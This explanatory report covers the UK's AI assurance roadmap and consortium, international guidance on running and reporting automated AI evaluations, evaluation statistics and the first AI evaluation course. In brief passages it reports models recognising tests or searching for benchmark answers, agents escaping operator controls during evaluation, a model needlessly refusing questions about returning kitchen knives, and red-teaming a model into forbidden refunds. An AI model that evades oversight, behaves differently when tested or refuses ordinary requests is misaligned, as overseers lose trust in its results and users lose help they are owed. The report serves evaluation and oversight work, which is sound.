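The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued on 3 September, treats assurance mainly as a way to get more businesses to adopt AI. According to its estimates, the industry employed about 12,500 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. The roadmap projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, which implies:

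(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.30, or growth of about 30% a year for 11 years

Such a forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. When the government's consortium launched in June 2026, techUK's technology director spoke of possible six-fold growth over a decade, about a third of the official projection. BCS, the professional body for IT that leads the consortium, published both figures in the same announcement.

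The size of the industry today also depends on how it is defined. The UK government gives one count of over 524 companies in the market and another, from its first analysis in November 2024, of 161 assurance firms based in Britain. Groves and colleagues cite figures that include only about 80 specialists. Wilensky's first mark of a profession is full-time work, and by the narrowest count relatively few British firms exist mainly to do assurance.

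The roadmap also describes problems with quality. Some assessors held certificates, but none came from an organisation that UKAS had accredited. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms, especially small ones, told officials that they struggled to recruit and keep skilled staff. The government compared three ways to improve quality, which the accountants' institute ICAEW summarises in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025).

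| Model | What receives approval | Main attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person, through certification or registration | Firms can prove their staff's skills, and newcomers get a career path | It needs courses and qualifications that are still scarce |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms work in a consistent way | It is slow and expensive, and may suggest agreement where there is none |
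| Accreditation | A firm | UKAS vouches for the firm's competence and impartiality | Few standards exist against which to judge firms |

The UK government thought professionalisation had the most potential in the near term because the market was not mature enough for the other two options, certifying assessment methods and accrediting firms. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer-security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI assessors also combine their methods differently for each client, so certifying one method would cover only part of a typical job. Firms' services varied too much for one set of accreditation requirements, so officials thought the most feasible option was to certify how a firm manages its work. UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit organisations that certify companies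 against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that many of the interviewees had criticised.

These objections also apply to certifying people. If nobody agrees on the best way to test a system, an examiner can't easily mark a candidate's answer about it. The government partly accepted this, saying that it might be premature to set up a regulated body straight away. It decided to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, and to consider certificates or a register later. Auditing would probably come first because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance. Starting with a code of ethics makes sense for a young field because the code does not depend on agreement about the best test.

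Starting with individuals fits less well with the finding that good assurance takes a team. A client could learn from a register that one assessor is qualified, but not whether the firm will also send a lawyer and someone who understands the client's industry. An individual assessor can also do little about a firm's dependence on one large client. Some form of accreditation for firms would eventually have to deal with these problems.

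The British plan also reverses Wilensky's usual order, because the state began the process and asked for a code of ethics in the first year. In that respect it is closer to Larson's German example than to her English and American ones.

Other professions already have some claim to the work. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, welcomed the roadmap but pointed out that assessors of AI could already use ISAE 3000, an international standard accountants use to check things other than financial accounts. She thought it debatable whether that standard would be enough. Abbott's theory predicts that neighbouring professions will make claims of this sort.

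### The four actions

The roadmap committed the government to four actions. DSIT would bring together a consortium to prepare for a future profession and write the code of ethics. It would work with the consortium on a framework of skills and competencies. The consortium would also map what information assessors need from their clients. Finally, an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund would pay for new ways of assessing highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026.

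The government could build the skills framework on a study it had already done with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, of what AI auditors need to know. They found that every auditor needs to understand risks, regulation and the relevant sector, and to be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. People who audit a company's governance rely more on skills such as leadership, while technical auditors need to know more about complex systems. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. These findings cover only auditors, but they broadly agree with the interviews by Groves and colleagues.

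A client may refuse to share training data for commercial reasons, or may put its own security at risk by handing over far more than the assessor needs. If the map of information set out what each kind of assessment requires, the client and assessor could agree on access before work began. The government said it would look for ways to put such guidelines into practice, but did not promise to make clients follow them.

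### The consortium and its first six months

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial one-year term. Emma McGuigan chairs it, and Sharron Gunn, chief executive of BCS, is vice-chair. According to BCS, the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It also includes two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards whom Groves and colleagues had interviewed. techUK leads an advisory group for industry.

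Several members have a stake in what the consortium decides. BCS already has a policy that AI practitioners should have to register professionally and ideally hold chartered status, and it says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. BSI sells assessments of AI. At the launch, the head of the Chartered Quality Institute wanted assurance to be based on established quality management, while the head of the National Physical Laboratory stressed scientific measurement. These bodies have relevant expertise, so leaving them out would be odd. But the people interviewed had shown the same pattern, tending to think their own organisation should be in charge.

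The consortium has five strands of work, and BCS lists what each should produce in the first year:

| Strand | First-year product |
|---|---|
| Skills | A skills and competencies framework |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Access to information | Requirements for the access that assessors need |
| Data standards and international compatibility | Recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to fit British rules with foreign ones |
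| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on the route to formal recognition |

This programme goes further than the roadmap by planning to design a registration process in its first year. The roadmap left registration until after the code and the skills framework were in place. BCS presents a register as a likely way for assessors to show that they follow the code. A register would help enforce the code if the consortium could remove assessors who broke it, but clients could still hire assessors who had never registered.

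Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT, the department behind the consortium. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transfers responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. It divides other work between departments but does not explicitly assign AI assurance to any of them. The consortium kept a political ally in Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced it. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

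The trade association techUK described the code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map as still under way in *One year on* (2026), its programme for a conference on 28 September. The conference was also due to discuss priorities for the Innovation Fund as it opened for applications, although the roadmap had promised a first round in the spring. By then the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to help deliver the fund's aims and to give assessors common measures.

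At the start of December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* still said only that the consortium was "driving work on the profession". No finished code of ethics or skills framework was publicly known by then, though the consortium's first year runs until June 2027.

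## Written guidance on running and reporting evaluations, 2025 to 2026

While Britain's consortium was still working on its code of ethics, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, agreed on how to run one common kind of test. It published the guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

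Members discussed AI evaluations in San Diego in December 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what they agreed on. Evaluators should decide on a purpose before testing, describe each evaluation separately, check their results for faults even when money is short, and consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures. Members could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

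The July guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, often with the help of another language model. The Network started with these because new outside evaluators will probably run them first. The guidance is for people who use existing tests, mostly to measure what a model can do.

### Testing a customer-service model

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer customers' questions about returns and hires an evaluator to choose between two models, A and B.

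The evaluator begins by writing down the evaluation's purpose, which determines the method. Finding out which model answers more questions correctly requires an average, while finding out whether either model could lose the client a lot of money requires a search for the worst case. The evaluator also needs to know which mistakes the client minds more. A shop, for example, loses money when a model wrongly promises a refund and may lose a customer when it wrongly refuses one.

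Next, the evaluator defines what the test measures. The evaluator might count an answer as correct if it says whether the customer can return the item, gives the right deadline and promises nothing that the shop's policy excludes. The definition should also state what the test does not measure, such as politeness. The Network wants evaluators to measure each skill separately. A single score would not show whether a model cannot find the right rule in the policy or cannot work out whether 30 days have passed.

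The evaluator then looks for public benchmarks. Software packages such as Inspect and Moonshot include many. The evaluator reads some of the questions in each candidate and records what the benchmark is said to measure and whether that claim is believable. No public benchmark is likely to contain this shop's policy, so the evaluator might settle for one with questions about other companies' written rules. That benchmark tests only a related skill, so the evaluator has to justify the link to the skill the shop cares about, perhaps with help from staff who handle returns.

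A suitable benchmark also has to be the right difficulty, since it can't separate the two models if both score 99%. Human scores help too, because a model that scores 80% is close to the shop's own staff if they score 82% but well below them if they score 98%. The evaluator should also consider whether the questions have leaked into the models' training data.

Before going further, the evaluator decides whether software should mark the answers. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Software can check a deadline but is worse at judging whether an answer would confuse a customer.

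The last part of planning is the protocol, which sets out how the evaluator will ask the questions and score the answers. Test conditions should resemble real use as far as the budget allows. Customers write in fragments, leave out the date of purchase and ask two things at once, so a test of tidy exam questions may overstate how well both models would perform.

### Identical conditions or best performance

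The Network wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. Whether every model should also get the same prompt and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

Suppose A answers 80% of the questions correctly and B answers 72% with the same plain prompt. The evaluator notices that B fails to follow instructions that come after a long document. Moving the instructions to the top raises B's score to 86%, while the best prompt for A raises its score only to 82%. A is the better choice if the shop plans to use one fixed prompt and switch between suppliers, but B is better if the shop will pick one model and adapt the prompt to it.

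The adjustments to B's prompt are a simple case of capability elicitation. The Network thinks elicitation matters even when the evaluator wants typical rather than best performance, because the test should reflect how the model would perform in practice. An evaluator learns little about that from a prompt that no competent business would keep using.

Using different prompts for different models can also unintentionally favour one model. If an evaluator spends a week improving B's prompt and an hour on A's, the results partly reflect that difference in effort. The Network does not require equal effort, but it wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they tried and dropped. Readers could use that record to spot the imbalance.

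Tuning can also fit a prompt to particular questions by luck. To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three groups with no overlap. With 400 questions, the split might look like this:

| Group | Suggested size | Out of 400 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | 4 | Trying things by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 296 | Improving prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 100 | Producing the final score |

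The evaluator must not look at the last 100 questions while tuning. The Network says that testing and tuning on the same questions is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The drawback is that three quarters of the questions don't count toward the final score. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in a group usually matters more, so an evaluator with 20,000 questions could tune on a much smaller share.

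The record should also include the temperature (although answers can vary even at zero), how much the model reasons before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company hosts it. The same model may have materially different abilities at two hosts, for example because one has compressed it to save money, so the shop would want the test to use the host it intends to buy from.

### Checking the grader and finding faults

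If the questions need free-form answers, the evaluator may use a language model as the judge, with a written marking scheme. The judge can make mistakes, such as rewarding long, courteous answers or accepting "about a month" when the policy specifies 30 days. Using the same judge for both models does not remove the problem, because a judge that overrates long answers will favour whichever model writes them.

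The Network therefore wants people to mark a representative sample of the answers, so the evaluator can compare their marks with the judge's. In the shop's case, returns staff could do this without seeing the judge's decisions. If the marks disagree, the evaluator can rewrite the marking scheme, add other judges, or use a fixed rule for simple matters such as the deadline. But the guidance lets the evaluator decide how large the sample should be and how much disagreement is acceptable, so two firms could both follow it and rely on judges of very different quality. Similarly, two companies can both satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with very different amounts of work.

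When the test is ready, the evaluator runs it on a few questions before paying for the rest. The evaluator numbers each version of the code so that each result can be traced to the exact test that produced it. The evaluator also keeps full logs of what the model and the judge wrote, and labels each run so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final result.

Reading the logs can change how an evaluator interprets a score. Suppose five of B's 14 wrong answers are refusals, because B treated questions about returning kitchen knives as dangerous. If the evaluator rewrites the prompt and repeats the test on the same 100 questions, they become tuning questions. If the software had instead cut off the answers by mistake, a repeat would be reasonable. The Network tells evaluators to consider whether a fault justifies rerunning part of the test, but telling a fault in the test from a fault in the model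 takes judgement. This is a good reason to read logs carefully during tuning, when changes do no harm.

The guidance says evaluators should also remove a model's internet access unless the task needs it, because the model may search for the benchmark's answers. They should report any sign that the model recognised the test, since it may then behave differently. A model that never mentions the test may still have recognised it.

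The Network suggests checking whether a host is running a weakened version of a model by comparing results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores. This is one of its weaker suggestions, because the four exploratory questions could reveal only a large fault. Using results from the tuning group for the comparison would be a better check.

### What the guidance leaves out

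Even an evaluator who followed every step would leave the shop with important questions.

| Outside the guidance | What the shop still would not know |
|---|---|
| Agents | Whether the model issues refunds correctly once it can use the payment system |
| Red teaming | Whether a persistent customer can talk it into a forbidden refund |
| Propensities (what a model tends to do) | Whether it steers customers towards store credit |
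| Studies of how much a model helps people | Whether staff settle complaints faster with its help |
| Building new tests | How to write good questions about the shop's own policy |
| Interpreting results | Whether 86% is good enough |

The Network also leaves out open-ended real-world trials and assessments that need subject experts. It points readers to other documents on some of these topics, and it says that many of its practices apply to agents too. But the lack of advice on building tests is a serious limitation for commercial work. Chowdhury's client in the car industry, for example, needed a test that did not exist.

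Network members have begun to fill some of the gaps in separate articles, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute covers testing whole systems, including how to build realistic test environments and how to combine grading by fixed rules, language models and people. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The Network calls it an open question which steps a poorly funded evaluator should put first. Its next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

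### The American drafts

Much of the Network's advice comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the US standards agency. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two closely. The draft is also meant for developers and businesses that use AI, and it covers AI agents. The Network was still citing the first draft in July, and no final version was publicly known by early December.

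The resemblance between the two documents is deliberate. NIST (2026) said in February that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of its AI centre's efforts, including this draft, and that the centre would continue to advocate US interests in the Network. An international standard of practice can therefore also serve one member's policy, though that does not make its advice on splitting data or reading logs less sound.

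Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose one customer-service model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, while another answers each question correctly nine times out of ten. Their average accuracy is the same, but a shop using the first model could send the questions it always gets wrong to staff, whereas the second model might fail on any question.

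NIST has also been preparing a formal standard on testing and evaluation, which is more general and much further from completion. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a framework that would define the main terms and help organisations choose methods for their own purposes, without prescribing the methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly. NIST plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a full text to offer to the American committee on AI standards. The committee could then propose it to the international bodies ISO and IEC, where NIST would have no more influence than other contributors. On 30 July 2026, a year after the outline, NIST still listed no draft text for this standard, although a parallel draft on documenting models and datasets had reached public comment.

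The outline does offer useful definitions. Evaluation is the general term for judging how far something meets documented criteria, and testing is a form of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, a shop's model that answers questions about returns exactly as the contract required would pass verification, but it would fail validation if most customers wanted to know where their parcels were.

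The Network uses some of the same words differently. In its guidance, an "evaluation" is a set of tasks for a model, and a "testing run" is the whole collection of evaluations. The Network acknowledges that other people call the first a benchmark and the second an evaluation. An evaluator who read both documents would have to translate between them.

Two newer American documents cover matters outside the Network's guidance. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. NIST and two security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The summer's escapes had shown the need for such advice.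 For instance, evaluators should confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work.

### What a report should contain

Readers can judge an evaluation only from what the evaluator tells them about it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and derived a checklist for reports. Under the checklist, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings when reporting each of six kinds of information. The researchers then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced models, giving 2 for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

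| Information | What the evaluator should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope, purpose, and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Procedure, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How someone chose the evaluators, and who paid them | 0.15 |
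| Review | Independent checks, contact details and ways to correct mistakes | 1.10 |

The average score across the six kinds of information and the three principles was 0.86. Scores could differ widely within a single company, ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results obsolete. Only three gave any information on integrity, mostly about the people who had provided human scores for comparison rather than the evaluators.

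These scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that disclosed that it had no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for review. The researchers also chose the reports themselves and used a coarse scale. Still, the low scores for access and integrity are informative, because these facts are easy to report. An evaluator knows how many days the work took and who paid for it. Often nobody required the information. Of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about integrity and two about access. The AEF-1 standard covers both.

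Audit Cards describe a whole evaluation, but comparing individual scores requires more technical detail. For example, researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on the same well-known benchmark, because they ran the test with different software. *Every Eval Ever*, the shared database, keeps both results and the information that explains the gap. Each record includes the tester, the model, the settings and any individual answers. It also shows whether the tester developed the model, how the tester got access to it, and how to read the score, since 0.31 may be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a test of coding.

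The project accepts incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. Contributors cannot quietly overwrite a record later. Software checks each record's form, but this does not prove that its contents are true. By June 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that arrived in 31 formats. Model providers named the platform that ran the model only 2% of the time and disclosed the temperature less than 25% of the time, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

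*Evaluation Cards* combines such results with descriptions of the benchmarks. Its full framework covers a test from design to publication and later maintenance. Part of the framework is implemented in 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. For each result, a reader can see whether there is enough information to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree with it. The shop in the example could look up model A and learn that only its developer had published a score. The project gives no grades. It leaves a missing field visibly blank and treats it as "a claim not made", according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*.

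Among about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where different organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

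The median benchmark had information in only three of the 28 fields (10.7%). This figure needs more caution because much of the information comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median therefore partly reflects how much the project has collected, and some benchmark makers may have published details that it has not yet picked up.

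### What to share and what to withhold

Complete disclosure would sometimes be dangerous. Canada's AI Safety Institute discusses the limits in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the country's industry ministry published as one of the articles that accompany the Network's guidance. It sets five minimum requirements for a report:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
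- the method
- the exact model or system and its settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

The article does not count how many reports meet these requirements. It explains the requirement to report uncertainty with an example in which a score of 83 out of 100 is compatible with anything from 74% to 89% on similar questions. By that reasoning, the shop's scores of 82% for A and 86% for B may not reflect a real difference.

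Evaluators should withhold dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons and methods of attack that would help criminals. They should also keep back a large share of their test questions, because developers may otherwise train models on them. The Canadian institute suggests different versions for different readers. The public might get a general description of an attack on the shop's model, a government institute more of the detail, and the developer everything it needs to fix the flaw.

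Withholding the questions protects the test but makes it harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation without them. ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they wrote and validated the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. This helps readers understand the test, but they still have to take the evaluator's word for the result. Disclosures about integrity, which were the scarcest in the 20 reports, are therefore more important when questions are withheld.

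### Whether anyone follows the guidance

There is no publicly known survey of how many evaluators follow the Network's guidance. The counts of missing information don't show this, because the researchers gathered them before July 2026, but they could serve as a baseline if someone repeated them in a year or two.

Governments have so far done more to distribute the guidance than to require it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a short summary in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). In March 2026 the US government's purchasing agency and NIST's AI centre agreed to write guidelines and checklists for federal agencies that test AI before using it, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. If agencies adopt them, companies that sell to the government will have a reason to learn the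 same methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the Network notes, but a developer could meet that requirement without using the Network's guidance.

The reporting formats have some users. The *Every Eval Ever* database had received over a hundred contributions by May 2026, and a proposal within the Drupal project, which makes software for building websites, would use the database's format for test results. But the database's organisers convert many results from public rankings themselves, so its size does not prove that evaluators have changed how they report. Anka Reuel of Stanford helped to write all three proposals, including Audit Cards, which suggests that the effort still depends on a fairly small group of people.

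Evaluators and developers have little to gain from filling in more fields. Thorough reports take time that small firms may not have, and a developer that discloses its settings makes it easier for others to challenge its scores. *Evaluation Cards* has one field that depends entirely on voluntary disclosure. It records whether a model or benchmark is still in use or has been replaced by something newer, and nobody had filled it in when the researchers took their count.

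## Evaluation literacy and the first courses and certificates, 2025 to 2026

Evaluation literacy is the ability to choose, run, read and criticise an AI evaluation, including knowing what its result does not show. Readers without it may be unable to tell whether a report's conclusions follow from its numbers, so even a thorough report is of little use to them. Many organisations do not know how to start an evaluation, according to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, an issue of a monthly newsletter by researchers in the field. The first academic course devoted to AI evaluation began in February 2026, and several bodies sell certificates in it or in related subjects.

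### Evaluators, product teams and buyers

Suppose a city's housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about rent and repairs. A software company builds it on another firm's language model, an outside evaluator tests it, and a housing official decides whether to buy it. Each of them needs a different kind of evaluation literacy.

The evaluator needs the most skills, having to turn "gives tenants correct advice" into a definition, draw a sample of questions, check the grader, work out how uncertain the result is and write it all down. Guidance published in 2026 by the Evals-Consensus project covers a similar range of tasks. The project used public consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes the result as the first consensus guidance of its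 kind. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds recognising when the evidence does not support a conclusion, a skill that is harder to put in a checklist.

The software company's product team has to test the whole application, including the documents it searches, its filters and its tools. The International Network, or NAAIMES, argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that this takes technical, operational and domain expertise. The team needs realistic conditions, representative questions and a meaningful threshold. It also needs to know facts about its domain, such as that a broken boiler is more urgent in January than in July, but it doesn't need to know how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities.

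Product teams also have to check that an application actually did what it appeared to do. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* summarises a study which found that many tests for AI agents award points for actions such as clicking "Save" without confirming that the database changed. A housing chatbot could pass such a test by filling in a repair form, even if the request never reached a plumber.

The official can leave the calculations to others but has to know what to ask. Kalkar and colleagues think a finding should apply only within a stated boundary that specifies the version tested, its permitted uses, its users, the tools connected to it and anything the evaluator left out. If the evaluator tested last spring's version with English-speaking tenants, the official has learned little about this autumn's version or about tenants who write in Spanish.

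Officials should also be wary of the scores that developers advertise. A study in the AI Evaluation Digest counted 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the benchmarks highlighted in the announcements, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, so a buyer would often have had no rival's score to compare with.

### A four-point lead

Suppose the evaluator tests two models in the housing chatbot on the same 200 questions. Model A answers 156 correctly (78%) and model B answers 148 (74%). The official wants to know whether A is better.

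The 200 questions are a sample of everything tenants might ask, and a different sample would have produced different scores. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% margin of error. If they repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true gap. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.084

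The gap is therefore 4 points, plus or minus about 8. The data are compatible with anything from A being 12 points better to B being 4 points better.

This calculation wastes information by ignoring that both models answered the same questions. If the sample happened to include many hard questions, both scores would be lower. A paired analysis removes much of this shared variation by comparing the models question by question.

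| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 142 | 14 |
| A wrong | 6 | 38 |

On 180 questions, the models were both right or both wrong. The difference between their scores comes entirely from the other 20, of which A alone got 14 right and B alone got 6. The margin becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √(14 + 6 − (14 − 6)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.043

The gap is now 4 points, plus or minus about 4.3. This estimate is almost twice as precise, but the range still just includes zero. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses would split 14 to 6, or more unevenly, about 12% of the time.

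A is probably somewhat better, but the evidence is too weak for the official to conclude that it is, or that the models are equally good. It may therefore be sensible to choose B if B is much cheaper. The evaluator could also ask more questions. With 800 questions and the same proportions, the margin of error would fall to about 2.2 points and A's lead would be clear.

A reader who sees only "78%" and "74%" cannot do the paired calculation, because it requires the result for each question. This is a practical reason to publish individual answers, as some contributors to the *Every Eval Ever* database do.

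### What the grader does to the gap

So far, the example has assumed that the marks are correct. Suppose instead that 78% and 74% are the models' true scores, and that a language model does the marking. It accepts 95% of right answers but also 10% of wrong ones. On average, the evaluator will see:

measured score = 0.95 × true score + 0.10 × (1 − true score)

This gives 76.3% for A and 72.9% for B, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.4. The grader treats both models alike but makes them look more similar than they are.

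An evaluator who has compared the grader's marks with human ones can estimate the two error rates and reverse the formula by subtracting 0.10 from each measured score and dividing the result by 0.85. This restores the 4-point gap but widens the margin of error by about 18%. The true uncertainty is greater still, because the error rates are estimated from a limited number of answers.

The correction works only if the grader makes the same mistakes with both models. If B's wrong answers sounded more confident and the grader accepted 30% of them, B's measured score would be 78.1% and B would overtake A. A possible real case is EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark for how well models avoid behaving like clingy companions. A version of Anthropic's Claude did all the marking for violations, and Claude models came top in four of the nine categories, as the AI Evaluation Digest pointed out. They may have deserved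 those results, but repeating the marking with people, or with another company's model, would help to show whether the judge favoured Claude models.

### Faults that no margin of error reveals

An evaluator could not tell from these formulas that some of the questions had leaked. Suppose 40 of the 200 were in A's training data and A got all of them right. A would then have answered only 116 of the other 160 correctly, or 72.5%. If B did equally well on both groups of questions, B would be the better model for new questions, but the paired analysis would still show A ahead by 4 points, plus or minus 4.3.

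An outside evaluator can look for such problems with questions the developer has never seen. In May 2026, NIST's AI centre judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. According to the AI Evaluation Digest, the model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on a hidden set the centre had chosen in advance. This result does not prove that questions leaked, since DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did best.

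Repeated questions cause a different error, because the usual formula counts each copy as new evidence. Researchers at Google DeepMind found about 740 near-copies in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, including 78 questions that appeared under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine" (AI Evaluation Digest). If the housing test consisted of 100 questions that each appeared twice, and both models gave the same results on each copy, the correct margin would be about 6.1 points instead of 4.3.

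Poor construct validity is harder to fix, because more data can make it worse. If the evaluator took all 200 questions from the housing office's own leaflet, the scores would measure how well the models answer tidy questions with published answers, but tenants write things like "they said Tuesday and nobody came". With 2,000 leaflet questions, the margin of error would shrink, and the official might then trust the wrong test.

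Personality tests are an extreme case. In June the digest described a study that gave leading language models standard questionnaires designed for people. Between 81% and 90% of the models' apparent personality came from habits of answering in a particular direction, whatever the question was about, compared with 9% to 16% in humans. A researcher could measure those habits precisely and still learn almost nothing about a model's character.

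Software can now find some of these faults. BenchGuard, which uses leading models to audit tests of AI agents, found that many apparent failures by agents came from mistakes in the tests, such as instructions that pointed to the wrong file and graders that rejected valid answers. It caught faults that expert reviewers had missed, for less than $15 a run. Evaluators who use such tools will spend less time searching for faults and more time deciding which reported faults are real and whether they change the conclusion.

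### The International Programme on AI Evaluation

The most ambitious attempt to teach all this is the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which ran from February to May 2026. The Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) describes José Hernández-Orallo, one of its professors, as the programme's driving force. The Valencian research network ValgrAI sponsored the programme, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for it. ValgrAI's *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* sets out 150 hours of activities: 90 online, 20 of hands-on courses and 40 in Valencia during a final week. Participants received full scholarships and worked towards an Expert Diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a normal year's study.

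The organisers' announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, lists ten modules. Three cover the groundwork: an introduction, how AI models are built, and metrics and experimental methods. Four teach ways of testing (benchmarks, red teaming, construct-based evaluation and studies of real-world effects) that roughly match four of the six traditions Burden and colleagues described. The other three cover governance, the study of models' internal calculations, and whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended and whether they could contain it if it did not. Each module includes a small project using common tools such as Inspect. In the capstone project, small teams carry out an original evaluation with help from mentors.

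The organisers wanted graduate students and people who might make decisions about AI, including technical researchers at safety teams. They told applicants to expect about 20 hours of work a week, so participants must have worked a good deal outside the 150 scheduled hours. The lecturers came from universities, government bodies such as the EU's AI Office, evaluation nonprofits, and companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some lectures were open to the public, including one by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich on estimating uncertainty.

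More than 600 people applied for the 40 places (Mason-Williams, 2026, *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*). ValgrAI said the programme was needed because government institutes and leading developers are short of evaluation experts, but it gave no figures. The number of applicants shows that many people want to learn evaluation, but it doesn't show that employers have jobs they cannot fill.

Little is known about how the first cohort did. In May the AI Evaluation Digest announced that a cohort of "30+" had reached the final week, which could mean that nearly all of the 40 remained or that several had dropped out. Mason-Williams, a PhD student who took part, presented research with Microsoft on how models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. He came away more alert to whether a method measures what it is supposed to, and convinced that no single evaluation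 suits every question. His account is encouraging, but he already did research on AI and the programme had chosen him from many applicants. By early December no results for the whole cohort were publicly known, such as test scores from before and after the programme or the jobs that graduates took.

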